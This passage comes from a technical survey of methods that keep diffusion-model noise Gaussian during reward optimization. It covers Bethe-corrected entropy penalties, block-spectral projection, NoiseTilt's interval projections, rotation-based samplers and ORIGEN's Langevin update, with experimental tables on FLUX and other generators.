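The first product covers single entries and the second covers neighbouring pairs. The functions ψ, called potentials, make some values or pairs of values more likely than others. Z scales the total probability to 1, but computing it requires an infeasible integral over all possible vectors.

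The Bethe approximation avoids Z by building the density from the distributions of single entries and pairs. For three entries in a row, where only neighbours interact, the result is exact:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁, x₂) · p(x₂, x₃)/p(x₂).

The middle entry appears in both pairs, so the formula divides by its own density once. On a grid that wraps around at the edges, every entry belongs to four pairs and the formula must divide by its density three times. The grid has two pairs per entry, so the correction is −3/2 per pair:

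loss = D₂ − (3/2) · D₁.

D₁ is the divergence of single values from a one-dimensional Gaussian, and D₂ is the divergence of neighbouring pairs from two independent Gaussians. The minus sign in the loss does not reward a bad histogram, because D₂ already includes the mismatch in both of its entries. If both entries have the same distribution, D₂ = 2D₁ + I, where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one entry reveals about its neighbour. The loss is therefore I + D₁/2 per pair, or D₁ + 2I per entry, which counts the mismatch of each value once and the mutual information of each neighbouring pair once. Weller, in *Bethe and Related Pairwise Entropy Approximations*, writes the Bethe entropy in the same way, as the entropies of single variables minus the mutual information of each connected pair.

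The formula is exact for chains and trees but only approximate for a grid, which contains loops. Chang and colleagues measured the error on three correlated Gaussian fields whose true divergence they could calculate. Values alone underestimated the divergence by 22% to 27%. Pairs without the correction overestimated it by 214% to 229%, while the corrected estimate was off by only 2.6% to 5.0%. The overestimate is so large because uncorrected pairs count D₁ four times, and D₁ makes up roughly three quarters of the total. However, these fields favour the method because only neighbours interact directly in them, which matches the model's assumption.

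### Estimating the densities

Each divergence is the difference between two averages over the observed values v:

D = average of [−log g(v)] − average of [−log p̂(v)],

where p̂ is an estimate of the density of the observations. For single values, the first average is half the mean square plus a constant. Minimizing it alone would shrink every entry towards zero, just as the plain likelihood does. The second average is the entropy, which increases as the values spread out. The two effects balance when the values have a Gaussian distribution.

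An ordinary histogram has no useful gradient, because its counts change only when a value crosses from one bin to another. The method therefore uses kernel density estimation, which places a narrow Gaussian bump K on every observation and averages the bumps:

p̂(v) = (1/N) · Σ K(v − vⱼ).

This estimate varies smoothly with the entries. The width of the bumps determines how much detail the estimate keeps. Chang and colleagues suggest Scott's rule, which for N observations gives a width of N^(−1/5) for single values and N^(−1/6) for pairs. With 16,384 values, the width for single values is about 0.14.

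Comparing every value with every other takes N² calculations, or about 268 million for 16,384 values. Chang and colleagues instead compare each value with a fixed set of bins. With 128 bins, this takes about 2.1 million calculations, and the number grows in proportion to N. They report no noticeable loss of quality.

### Averaged copies of the noise

The pair term compares only adjacent entries, so the method also computes the loss on smaller copies of the latent. It makes these copies by averaging 2 × 2 blocks and doubling the averages, as in the cake test.

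Four entries show why the factor is 2. If z₁ to z₄ are independent with variance 1, their sum has variance 4. Dividing the sum by 4 divides the variance by 16:

variance of (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/4 = 4/16 = 1/4.

Multiplying by 2 restores the standard deviation from 1/2 to 1, so true noise is standard Gaussian at every level and the same loss applies throughout.

The factor also doubles any offset that the four entries share. Suppose each 4 × 4 block of a latent has its own offset, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3. At full resolution, the variance rises from 1 to 1.09 and the divergence of the values is only about 0.002. At quarter resolution, the offsets are four times as large, so the variance is 2.44 and the divergence is about 0.27.

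Chang and colleagues use full, half and quarter resolution, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

### Adding the parts one at a time

Chang and colleagues tested what each part contributes by starting from a checkerboard and optimizing several versions of the loss at a learning rate of 0.05. The table gives D₁, the resulting divergence of the values, at each resolution. "Pyramid" means the loss also includes the half- and quarter-resolution copies.

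| Loss | Full | Half | Quarter | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting pattern) | 1.634 | 2.898 | 8.647 | 32.386 |
| Values | 0.001 | 0.561 | 3.866 | 17.095 |
| Values, pyramid | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.463 |
| Pairs | 0.001 | 0.146 | 1.906 | 9.045 |
| Pairs, pyramid | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| Pairs with Bethe correction | 0.002 | 0.090 | 1.223 | 6.674 |
| Pairs with Bethe correction, pyramid | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
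| True noise | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.026 |

The eighth-resolution column is the most informative because none of the losses includes that level. At this resolution, the complete penalty came close to true noise, and leaving out the Bethe correction made the divergence more than four times as large. Matching the values at three levels gave almost perfect histograms at those levels, but Chang and colleagues found that it did not produce high-quality noise. The pair term was needed to break up the spatial pattern.

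These results come from one pattern and one learning rate, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that how much each part contributes varies with the input. In the values-only run, the entries ended up with a nearly Gaussian histogram, even though the value term should not break up a perfect checkerboard because, like the norm and KL penalties, it gives equal entries equal gradients. Something else must have separated the entries, possibly a little noise in the starting pattern or rounding errors.

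### Recovering noise from a half-noise latent

The 5,000-step run on the half-noise cake latent is a more realistic test. The spectral penalty removed the hidden picture, but the KL penalty did not. The table also includes the norm and entropy penalties and the half-resolution measurements.

| Noise or penalty | Learning rate | Full | Half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | – | 0.020 | 0.173 | 1.288 |
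| Norm penalty | 0.1 | 0.339 | 0.206 | 1.329 |
| Spectral penalty | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| True noise | – | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

The prompt "A photo of a house" gave about as good an image with the entropy penalty's noise as with random noise. Chang and colleagues conclude that their method recovers Gaussian noise more accurately than the others. The table doesn't quite support this, because it reports the same kind of divergence that the entropy penalty minimizes. The spectral penalty optimizes other statistics, yet its noise was still close to true noise at all three resolutions.

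The entropy penalty is also lower for optimized noise than for true Gaussian noise. A real draw has an irregular histogram because it contains a limited number of entries, and the optimizer smooths out these irregularities, which makes the noise too regular. This seems harmless in the house image, but it means that minimizing the loss fully goes too far. A reasonable stopping point is the loss of a fresh Gaussian draw.

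With the norm penalty, the divergence at full resolution unexpectedly rose from 0.020 to 0.339. The penalty's gradient can only rescale the vector, and a rescaling large enough to cause that rise would also have greatly changed the quarter-resolution value, so the optimizer is a more likely cause. Adam, for instance, adjusts the step for each entry separately, so it can change the shape of the histogram even when the gradient alone would not.

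### Separating the loss from the optimizer

When an optimizer takes large steps, its random jumps can make a weak loss seem to work well. To illustrate, replacing half of a vector's variance with fresh noise halves every autocorrelation, so doing this five times leaves about 3% of the original autocorrelation, even without a regularizer.

Even an optimizer with no random numbers can behave this way. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (Kong and Tao, 2020) studies objectives with both broad slopes and fine detail. If the learning rate is too large to follow the detail, gradient descent can become chaotic. It then keeps moving instead of settling at a minimum, and visits points as if it were sampling from a probability distribution.

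The distinction matters for reward optimization because random movement erases useful changes along with harmful ones. Random movement also depends on the learning rate, so a regularizer that relies on it may stop working when someone changes that rate for a different reward.

For this reason, Chang and colleagues counted only stable runs, in which the mean squared change between the last two vectors was at most 0.005. This limit is fairly loose, since it allows a typical entry to move by 0.07 in one step, and a whole vector of 16,384 entries to move by about 9 units. The entropy penalty stayed within the limit up to a learning rate of 0.15. The other methods often produced their best images at learning rates where they were unstable.

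This comparison used the same structured starting vectors on which the norm penalty had failed, containing 0% to 75% noise. The entropy penalty worked well on image latents and reward gradients but less well on checkerboards. It was generally effective when the input contained at least 25% noise. Chang and colleagues describe its image quality in stable runs as competitive with that of the spectral penalty and ReNoise, a more modest claim than their conclusion from the cake test. Its clearer advantage is that it works over a wider range of learning rates.

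### Computing time

The entropy penalty took 15.0 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.46 for the norm penalty and 0.71 for the spectral penalty. The density estimates account for most of the difference. In a separate test of different sizes, a step took 6.0 milliseconds at 64 × 64, 15.1 at 512 × 512 and 79.5 at 1024 × 1024. The 15-millisecond figure matches the 512 × 512 result, so a step on a typical latent may take closer to 6 milliseconds. Memory use rose from 4.3 MB at 64 × 64 to 889 MB at 1024 × 1024.

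Even 15 milliseconds would add just over 1% to the 1.2-second optimization steps that Hwang and colleagues reported for FLUX. The extra time is worthwhile if the penalty improves the images. On SDXL-Turbo, the penalty preserved most held-out rewards better than the other penalties did.

### What neighbouring pairs can miss

Chang and colleagues show a failure with a clean latent, made from a picture of a bat with no added noise. After optimization, the latent still had large-scale structure, and the prompt "A photo of a house" produced a degraded image. They point out that practical inputs are rarely so far from noise. This defence is fair for reward optimization because it starts from a fresh Gaussian draw, but a long run with a strong reward could still introduce similar structure.

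The failure occurs because the pairs span only short distances. At quarter resolution, a 64 × 64 channel is 16 × 16, and two neighbouring entries cover a strip 8 entries long in the original. Distant regions of a picture can be related without a chain of related neighbours between them. Under the model's assumption that every longer-range relation passes through such a chain, making all neighbours independent would remove those relations too. Adding more levels would cover longer distances, but two levels further down each channel has only 16 entries, too few for a reliable density estimate.

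Exact copies are the clearest example of dependence that these checks miss. If the right half of every channel repeats the left half, each entry is 32 positions from its copy at full resolution and still 8 at quarter resolution, so the two are never neighbours. The values and neighbouring pairs look normal at every level, apart from slightly larger random errors. Four identical channels also pass if the pairs come from within each channel.

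Some shorter patterns go largely undetected at every level. One example is a diagonal wave whose values repeat the sequence 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 along each row and column, with enough Gaussian noise added to bring the variance to 1. Horizontal and vertical neighbours have zero correlation because the wave shifts by a quarter of a cycle from one entry to the next. If the blocks line up with the sequence, the wave also cancels in every 2 × 2 average, and the variance at the coarser levels falls only to 0.875. That adds about 0.004 to the divergence, which is hard to notice next to the 0.014 of true noise. The wave is easy to see in the power spectrum, where the normalized magnitude is about 16 at one frequency in each channel instead of the usual 0.886.

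Other patterns involve more than two entries. *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding*, a study of vision, uses black-and-white textures in which every 2 × 2 tile has an even number of white pixels. Any two pixels in a tile are independent, but any three determine the fourth. The same rule could set the signs of Gaussian entries without changing their histogram. The pair term at full resolution would miss this pattern, but the averaged copies would help detect it. Blocks whose four entries all have the same sign would be twice as common as in true noise, so there would be too many extreme averages.

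The penalty also allows deliberate structure in the noise. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues used the correlation between the noise and a target picture's latent as the reward, so the optimization never ran a diffusion model. With a well-chosen weight on the penalty, the noise produced images with the target's layout in several versions of Stable Diffusion. It also produced a normal picture of a strawberry cake when that was the prompt. Too much weight on the reward made the noise copy the target latent, and too little left it random.

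In 16,384 dimensions, a correlation of 0.1 with a chosen target is almost 13 standard deviations from the zero expected for a fresh draw. Noise can therefore have ordinary local statistics and still be extremely unusual in the direction the reward favours.

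## Projecting the noise or its updates onto white-noise constraints

The penalties described so far all need a weight, and a weight that suits one reward can be too weak for another. Projection needs no weight because it replaces the vector after an update with the nearest one that satisfies a fixed set of equations. The quantities in those equations can't drift, however steep the reward. The simplest example is rescaling the noise to length √d. Hwang and Sung add equations for the power spectrum, which they chose so that a program can find the nearest vector exactly in one pass.

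### The white-noise feasible set

No fast formula is known for finding the nearest vector with a spectral penalty of exactly zero, which would be the obvious constraint. One obstacle is that, for a real vector, the Fourier coefficient at frequency d − k has the same magnitude as the one at k and the opposite phase, so changing one block of frequencies also changes another.

Hwang and Sung therefore keep only the first half. With every coefficient divided by √d, they set yₖ = ẑₖ for k from 1 to d/2 − 1. The coefficients at frequencies 0 and h = d/2 are real numbers, so they combine these into one complex number:

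y₀ = (ẑ₀ + i · ẑₕ)/√2.

The resulting d/2 complex numbers contain all the information in z. If z is Gaussian, they are independent, with a mean magnitude of √π/2, or about 0.886, and a mean squared magnitude of 1.

The method cuts y into blocks of B = 16 consecutive coefficients and requires, in every block,

Σ |yₖ| = 16 · √π/2 ≈ 14.18 and Σ |yₖ|² = 16.

These sums are the block's ℓ1 norm and its squared ℓ2 norm, and each must equal its expected value for white noise. The vectors that satisfy every equation form the feasible set. On FLUX, with d = 65,536, there are 2,048 blocks and 4,096 equations. Together, the equations fix the length of z at exactly 256, because ‖z‖² = 2‖y‖². Unlike the spectral penalty, this method sets a separate value for each block's power as well as its magnitude.

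The two equations also cap each coefficient's magnitude at 0.886 + √(0.2146 · 15) = 2.68, which it reaches when the other 15 magnitudes in its block are equal to each other. This prevents any single wave from dominating the noise. The cap is slightly too strict for real noise, since about 25 of the 32,768 coefficients in a fresh draw exceed it.

### Finding the nearest vector

The relation ‖z‖² = 2‖y‖² also holds for differences between vectors, so the nearest feasible y gives the nearest feasible z. Each equation involves only one block, so the program can solve each block separately.

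Within a block, the nearest complex number with a given magnitude has the same phase as the original. The projection therefore keeps all the phases and changes only the magnitudes aₖ = |yₖ|. It looks for new magnitudes sₖ ≥ 0 that minimize

Σ (sₖ − aₖ)²

and satisfy the two equations. The method of Lagrange multipliers shows that the solution must have the form

sₖ = c · max(aₖ − λ, 0),

where c and λ are the same for the whole block. In other words, the projection shifts the magnitudes, stretches or shrinks their differences, and sets any negative results to zero.

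If none of them reaches zero, the formula becomes simple. The equations fix the mean of the new magnitudes at 0.886 and their variance at 1 − π/4, so

sₖ = 0.886 + 0.463 · (aₖ − ā)/σ,

where ā and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the block's original magnitudes.

A magnitude more than 1.91σ below the mean would become negative. To handle this case, the program sorts the magnitudes and supposes that only the m largest stay above zero. If S₁ is their sum and S₂ the sum of their squares, then

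λ = S₁/m − (√(πB)/(2m)) · √((m·S₂ − S₁²)/(m − πB/4)).

The correct m is the one for which λ is less than the smallest magnitude kept but at least as large as the next one. The last denominator must be positive, so when B = 16, m is at least 13 and the projection can set at most three coefficients in a block to zero.

A block of four is small enough to work through by hand, and none of its magnitudes can reach zero. If the magnitudes are 1, 3, 3 and 9, their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 3.

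| Original magnitude | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | New magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.886 − 0.463 = 0.423 |
| 3 | −1/3 | 0.886 − 0.154 = 0.732 |
| 3 | −1/3 | 0.886 − 0.154 = 0.732 |
| 9 | 5/3 | 0.886 + 0.772 = 1.658 |

The new magnitudes add up to 3.545, which is 4 · √π/2, and their squares add up to 4. The same coefficient is still the largest, but its share of the block's power has fallen from 81% to 69%.

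Sorting the blocks takes time proportional to d · log B, and the Fourier transforms take time proportional to d · log d. In the FLUX experiments, Hwang and Sung found that the projection took about half a millisecond per step, or 0.04% of the running time.

### What the projection changes and what it keeps

Hwang and Sung drew a million Gaussian vectors with d = 65,536 and compared each with its projection. The lowest cosine similarity was 0.988, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. They take this as evidence that white noise lies close to the feasible set.

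The formula suggests that a typical draw has a similarity of about 0.989, so the lowest similarity is close to the typical one. At a length of 256, the projection therefore moves nearly every fresh draw by about 37 units. This makes the noise too regular, because the average magnitude normally varies from block to block, but after projection all 2,048 averages are identical. This may well not affect the generator's output, and only the first projection moves the vector this far for no reason, since later ones only correct what the updates changed.

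Projection can change structured noise almost completely. The vector 1, −1, 1, −1, … has all its power in one coefficient of y, with a magnitude of 181. The other coefficients are exactly zero and have no phase to keep, so the published method adds a tiny amount of random noise to them before projecting. The projection then lowers the peak to 2.68 and amplifies the random noise to full strength. The result has a cosine similarity of about 0.015 with the original. This removes the pattern, which a penalty may fail to do, but it also removes almost everything else in the vector.

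Projection removes less from more realistic patterns. When Hwang and Sung projected a latent that encoded the letter A, its spatial correlations fell, but it stayed very similar to the original. This is partly because projection leaves the phases unchanged, and they largely determine where things are in a picture.

The phases are also the main gap in the constraints, which don't restrict them even though they account for half of the numbers needed to describe the noise. If every phase in a feasible vector is zero, the waves all peak at the same position, and one entry of z is about 227 while the rest are small. The projection does not change this vector because its magnitudes are correct. A reward is unlikely to produce such an extreme case. However, the latent with a variance of 1.5 in one half and 0.5 in the other also has a nearly flat spectrum, so the projection would keep most of that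 imbalance.

### Projecting the vector or its gradient

In the first version of the paper, the method projected the noise vector after every update. The ICML 2026 version presents the method as gradient preconditioning, which reshapes the gradient before the optimizer uses it. Its printed algorithm computes the reward gradient, projects it onto the feasible set and passes the result to the Adam optimizer.

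Projecting the noise and projecting its updates guarantee different things. If the program projects the noise vector after the last update and generates the image from the result, the noise that the generator receives satisfies all 4,096 equations, has length 256 and has no coefficient above 2.68. This holds for any reward, learning rate or number of steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward improves, because the projection can undo part of an update.

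Projecting the gradient instead preserves the phase of each coefficient, so the projected gradient never points against the true one, and a sufficiently small plain gradient step still raises the reward. But the final vector may not be feasible, as the paper acknowledges, because adding feasible vectors usually gives an infeasible one. Suppose 200 steps each add 0.02 times a projected gradient, and one wave has the maximum magnitude and the same phase every time. Its coefficient grows by 200 · 0.02 · 2.68 = 10.7, about twelve times the normal magnitude, so the sum contains a strong pattern even though every projected gradient met the constraints.

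In their plain-language summary, Hwang and Sung write that every update stays within the space of valid random noise. This isn't strictly true of the algorithm, because Adam averages the current projected gradient with earlier ones and rescales each entry, so the final step usually violates the equations.

Projection also discards the gradient's size, so every projected gradient has length √d, whether the reward is steep or almost flat. Every block has the same power, so frequencies that barely affect the reward get as large a share of the step as those that affect it strongly. These equal shares spread changes across the spectrum instead of letting them build up in a few waves, but the fixed length could also move the noise a long way for little benefit once the reward has levelled off.

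The experiments project the gradient before each Adam step and the noise vector after it. The results therefore reflect both the guarantee from projecting the vector and the change in search direction from projecting the gradient.

### Experiments on FLUX

Hwang and Sung used FLUX-schnell, a one-step version of FLUX, and optimized four rewards one at a time, with the other three held out: Aesthetic Score, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. They used animals as prompts for the Aesthetic Score. For the other rewards, they took prompts from T2I-CompBench++, a set of prompts for testing whether images show the right objects, attributes and relations.

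Each run started from fresh Gaussian noise and took 200 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.02. The experiment compared projection with KL, kurtosis, norm, probability and spectral penalties. The penalties were also tested at half the learning rate, both with a fixed weight and with their gradients rescaled to match the reward's. With the Aesthetic Score as the target, the best penalty run reached about 7.5, compared with about 9 for projection. The other three rewards showed a similar pattern, and the held-out scores mostly stayed close to those of unoptimized images.

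A separate test on the Aesthetic Score removed the projection of the vector.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | PickScore (×100) | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.99 | 21.9 | 0.296 | 0.830 |
| No regularizer | 7.01 | 21.3 | 0.268 | 0.408 |
| Probability penalty | 7.02 | 21.8 | 0.286 | 0.700 |
| Spectral penalty | 7.13 | 22.0 | 0.292 | 0.754 |
| Gradient projection only | 8.65 | 21.8 | 0.289 | 0.768 |
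| Gradient and vector projection | 8.91 | 22.0 | 0.299 | 0.855 |

Projecting the gradient accounts for most of the gain in reward. Projecting the vector as well adds a little more and brings the held-out scores back to or above their starting level. Hwang and Sung conclude that gradient projection is the main cause of the improvement. They may be right, but the table has no run that projects only the vector, so it doesn't show how well the paper's first version works by itself.

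Surprisingly, the projected runs reached a higher reward than the unregularized one, which could have moved to any vector. Constraints can't raise the highest reward available, so the projection must have made the search faster, probably by spreading each step over many frequencies. The learning rate may also explain part of the gap, since the penalties ran at 0.01 and 0.02 but no higher. The penalty weights seem less important. Hwang and Sung tried weights from 0.5 to 4 for the norm, probability and spectral penalties, and the highest Aesthetic Score was 7.23.

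Projection kept its advantage on a larger set of 1,000 prompts. With PickScore as the target, it raised the score from 22.7 to 26.6, while the probability and spectral penalties reached 24.4. HPSv2 also rose further, to 0.315 compared with 0.303, although the held-out Aesthetic Score fell from 5.71 to 5.62. The rise in HPSv2 is weak evidence because HPSv2 shares a backbone with PickScore.

The rankings were similar on two other one-step generators. Projection reached an Aesthetic Score of 8.16 on SANA-Sprint, compared with 7.61 for the best penalty, and 8.57 on SD-Turbo, compared with 7.58. The SD-Turbo result needs some caution because the unoptimized images had an average ImageReward of −2.28, which suggests they were already broken. The run may therefore have measured how well the methods repair broken images as much as how well they improve good ones.

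The optimized FLUX images also differed more from ordinary images than two sets of ordinary images differ from each other, with an FID of 26.8 compared with 14.5, but they were no less varied. Hwang and Sung interpret the shift as an improvement, though FID can't distinguish improvement from reward hacking.

### Block size

Block size, rather than a penalty weight, determines how strict the method is. Small blocks leave individual coefficients little freedom. The sums of large blocks vary less in real noise, so the feasible set lies closer to fresh draws, but large blocks allow stronger patterns. The table gives the largest magnitude each size permits and the results for FLUX with the Aesthetic Score as the target.

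| Block size B | Largest magnitude | Aesthetic Score | PickScore (×100) | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.11 | 8.59 | 21.8 | 0.294 |
| 16 | 2.68 | 8.91 | 22.0 | 0.299 |
| 32 | 3.47 | 9.08 | 21.9 | 0.311 |
| 64 | 4.56 | 8.16 | 21.6 | 0.283 |
| 32,768 | 84.74 | 7.88 | 21.1 | 0.262 |

Group sizes from 8 to 32 work about equally well, so the size doesn't need careful tuning within this range. Hwang and Sung use 16, the same size as in the spectral penalty, although 32 did better on two of the three scores.

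With B = 32,768, the whole spectrum is one block and only two equations remain. A single wave could hold over a fifth of the power, and both held-out scores fell well below those of unoptimized images, so fixing only the total length and the average magnitude is not enough. The reward also fell, even though the looser equations permit more vectors. This again suggests that small blocks help the search as well as restricting it.

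### Intervals instead of equalities

White noise satisfies the block equations only on average. NoiseTilt, a sampling method from June 2026, is based on the objection that enforcing them exactly removes natural variation and so distorts noise that was already acceptable. It replaces each required value with an interval that contains 99.99% of the values found in true noise. The method changes a statistic only if it falls outside its interval, and then moves it just to the nearest endpoint.

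The main operation splits the vector into small tiles, for example of four entries each, and sorts the entries within each tile. It then sorts the smallest entries from all the tiles, and does the same for the second smallest, the third smallest and the largest. Each position in this doubly sorted table has its own allowed interval. The operation moves any value outside its interval to the nearest end, then reverses both sorts to return the values to their original places.

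The second sort is needed because a smooth ramp of sorted Gaussian values would satisfy intervals for the sorted values alone. The smallest of four independent Gaussian numbers has a median of about −1.0, and with 16,384 tiles the interval for that median runs from about −1.02 to −0.97. In the ramp, the four entries of a tile are almost equal, so the median of the smallest entries is close to 0. The projection lowers it to −0.97 and similarly raises the largest entries, which gives the tiles the spread they lacked.

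NoiseTilt then applies the same kind of intervals to the mean and the variation of each tile, at several tile sizes. It also runs the checks after a Fourier transform and after repeatedly replacing pairs of entries with their sums and differences, divided by √2. Gaussian noise stays Gaussian under these transforms, so the same intervals remain valid, but the transforms expose patterns that are hard to see in the original entries.

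The whole sequence barely changes typical noise, with a cosine similarity above 0.99999 between input and output. It moves a vector of norm 256 by at most about 1.1 units, compared with about 37 for the block equalities. Its guarantee is weaker, because each projection can disturb the statistics that earlier ones corrected, so the final vector may not satisfy every interval. It is also slower, taking about 68 milliseconds on FLUX, which adds 7.8% to the time of a sampling step.

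### Where NoiseTilt applies its projection

NoiseTilt doesn't optimize a starting vector over many rounds. It works inside a single run of a multi-step SDE sampler. Ordinary gradient guidance shifts the sampler's predicted next state towards a higher reward. NoiseTilt leaves that prediction unchanged and instead alters the noise that the sampler adds at each step:

ε_new = √ρ · W(g) + √(1 − ρ) · ε.

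Here g is the gradient of the reward on a rough estimate of the finished image, W is the interval projection, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The square roots keep the variance at about 1. The usual setting for image quality is ρ = 0.3, so 30% of the noise variance comes from the reward and 70% is random.

On FLUX, this raised the Aesthetic Score from 6.03 to 7.45 in a single 25-step run. The best of seven competing methods reached 7.14 with about 20 times as many network evaluations. With 500 evaluations, the best of 20 NoiseTilt images scored 7.97 on average. Direct Noise Optimization reached 6.77 with the same budget, but this was only enough for 20 updates, far fewer than the method normally uses.

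### Comparing the two projections

NoiseTilt also tests its sampler with other operations in place of W, including the block equalities. The rest of the setup is unchanged, with FLUX, 25 steps, animal prompts and the Aesthetic Score as the target.

| Operation on the gradient | Aesthetic Score | PickScore (×100) | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 6.03 | 21.4 | 0.276 | 1.054 |
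| None (raw gradient) | 6.24 | 22.1 | 0.298 | 1.291 |
| Rescaling to length √d | 7.10 | 21.5 | 0.279 | 0.891 |
| Block equalities | 7.21 | 21.7 | 0.290 | 1.139 |
| Confidence intervals | 7.45 | 22.0 | 0.293 | 1.257 |

The intervals did better than the equalities on every score, but the differences are modest and the test covers only 45 prompts. The raw gradient kept the best held-out scores but barely raised the reward, possibly because it was too small to change the noise much.

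The table measures how well each operation turns a structured gradient into plausible noise while keeping its direction useful. It doesn't directly test the objection to equalities, which concerns noise that was already acceptable. In these runs the projection acts only on reward gradients, which are highly structured, and never on the fresh noise. The intervals seem to convert gradients better, perhaps because they apply to the entries and tiles as well as the spectrum. Two-level sorting alone reached 7.34, above the equalities, with almost the same HPSv2.

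In a more relevant example with ordinary Gaussian noise, the equalities changed the vector visibly, while the intervals hardly changed it. But a visible change in the noise doesn't necessarily make the image worse, and the equalities gave good held-out scores in the one-step FLUX experiments. Intervals might also work better there, but testing this would require projecting the same noise vector hundreds of times.

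NoiseTilt also brings back a setting that must be tuned, ρ. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 increased the Aesthetic Score from 6.51 to 7.76, but the held-out scores fell once ρ went above about 0.3. At ρ = 1, the added noise comes entirely from the projected gradient. ImageReward at that setting was 0.958, below the 1.054 of unguided images, even though the noise at every step had gone through all the interval projections.

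## Search rules that preserve the Gaussian distribution

A projection corrects the noise after an update has distorted it. A search can instead use moves that turn one Gaussian draw into another. The noise then needs no correction until the reward starts to influence which moves the search makes.

### Rotating towards fresh noise

The basic move mixes the current vector with a fresh Gaussian draw e:

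z′ = cos(t) · z + sin(t) · e.

If z is also a Gaussian draw, each entry of z′ is the sum of two independent Gaussian numbers with variances cos²t and sin²t. These variances add to 1, and different entries stay independent, so z′ is exactly Gaussian. This holds for any angle t that doesn't depend on z or e. A small angle gives a vector close to z, and an angle of 90 degrees replaces z with e. Adding sin(t) · e to z without scaling z would increase the variance at every step.

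The move also gradually removes patterns in the starting vector. If sin(t) = 0.1, each step multiplies what remains of that vector by 0.995. After 200 steps, a checkerboard pattern has 37% of its original strength, and the rest of the vector is Gaussian noise.

Choosing between moves by their reward removes the guarantee that the noise stays Gaussian. Suppose the reward is linear, r = a · z, where a is a fixed vector of length 1, so the reward of a fresh draw has a standard deviation of 1. At each step, the search tries 16 rotations with sin(t) = 0.1 and keeps the one with the highest reward. The highest of 16 standard Gaussian draws averages 1.77, so each step adds about 0.18 to the reward, while multiplying by cos(t) shrinks the existing reward by 0.5%. These effects balance at a reward of about 35 standard deviations. By then the length of z has risen to about 133, even though every candidate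 came from a move that preserves Gaussian noise.

*NoiseTilt* uses the same formula to combine a projected gradient with fresh noise. The gradient isn't a random draw, so the guarantee fails here too.

### The reward-tilted distribution

Some departure from the Gaussian distribution is the purpose of the search. The reward-tilted distribution is a standard way to specify how much:

p*(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(r(M(z))/τ),

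where p is the Gaussian density and τ is the temperature. Each increase of τ in the reward multiplies a vector's density by e, about 2.7, relative to its Gaussian density. As *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) explains for images, a very high temperature leaves the original distribution unchanged, and a very low one concentrates it on the images with the highest reward. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that strong tilting can cause reward hacking or a loss of variety.

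The formula solves an optimization problem over distributions rather than vectors. p* is the distribution q that maximizes the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the Gaussian. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) also proves that tilting the noise tilts the generator's image distribution in the same way, and that no other noise distribution that produces this image distribution is closer to the Gaussian.

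Sampling from p* is very different from maximizing its density. For the linear reward, p* is a Gaussian distribution centred at a/τ instead of zero. At τ = 0.1, samples have an average reward of 10 and a length of about 128.4, and are still ordinary noise in the other 16,383 directions. The point of highest density is the centre, which has the same reward but a length of only 10 and no randomness. Maximizing the reward on the Gaussian shell gives a third result, 128 · a, which is a pure copy of the rewarded pattern.

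If the reward has a limited range, tilting can only make atypical noise so much more common. Brightness lies between 0 and 1, so tilting at τ = 0.1 multiplies the probability of any event by at most e¹⁰ (about 22,000). A fault that affects one Gaussian draw in a billion would then affect at most one tilted sample in 45,000. At τ = 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

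### Accepting and rejecting rotations

Chang and Ye prove that a simple rule can sample from p* using only reward scores. The rule proposes a fresh Gaussian vector each time and accepts it if its reward is higher than the current vector's. Otherwise, it accepts the new vector with probability exp((r_new − r_old)/τ) and keeps the old one if it rejects. Repeating this eventually produces samples from p*, but it can take a long time. In the linear example at τ = 0.1, the average reward under p* is 10, and only about one fresh draw in 10²³ has a reward above that.

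Rotations make the same rule more practical because they propose vectors near one that already has a high reward. *Elliptical slice sampling* (Murray, Adams and MacKay, 2010) traces this method to a 1999 publication by Radford Neal. It works because a rotation turns the pair (z, e) into another pair that is equally probable under the Gaussian distribution, and the reverse rotation restores the original pair. The Gaussian terms therefore cancel, so the acceptance rule depends only on the rewards.

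The angle still needs tuning, since large rotations rarely succeed and small ones explore slowly. A method by Murray and colleagues removes the need for this tuning. It draws a random threshold somewhat below the current reward, picks an angle from the full circle, and checks whether the new vector's reward exceeds the threshold. If it doesn't, the method narrows the range of angles around the current vector and tries again. Each attempt would require generating and scoring one image. Murray and colleagues developed the method for statistical models with Gaussian priors, not for image generators, but the proof doesn't depend on what the reward measures.

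*Psi-Sampler* (2025) adds the reward's gradient to this kind of proposal, so the search spends less time on random directions. It uses the samples as starting noise for a multi-step generator. An alternative in the same paper needs less compute. It draws many Gaussian vectors and keeps the highest-scoring few, but these only roughly approximate p*.

### ORIGEN's Langevin sampler

ORIGEN, the method of Min and colleagues for controlling which way objects face, also follows the gradient but has no acceptance test. Its update is

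z_new = √(1 − γ) · z + √γ · e + γη · ∇r(M(z)).

The first two terms are a rotation with sin²t = γ, and the third moves the vector uphill. The update approximates Langevin dynamics, a random process that combines a drift towards higher density with fresh noise. With infinitely small steps, it would sample from p* at temperature τ = 1/(2η). Min and colleagues point out that the update takes one more line of code than gradient ascent.

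They set η = 0.8, which corresponds to τ = 0.625, and γ = 0.3 for images with one object. Each step rotates the noise by 33 degrees, so the steps are far from infinitely small. For a linear reward, the samples would have the correct variance, but their centre would move 8% less than it should. Rewards that change sharply could cause larger errors, and there is no acceptance test to correct them.

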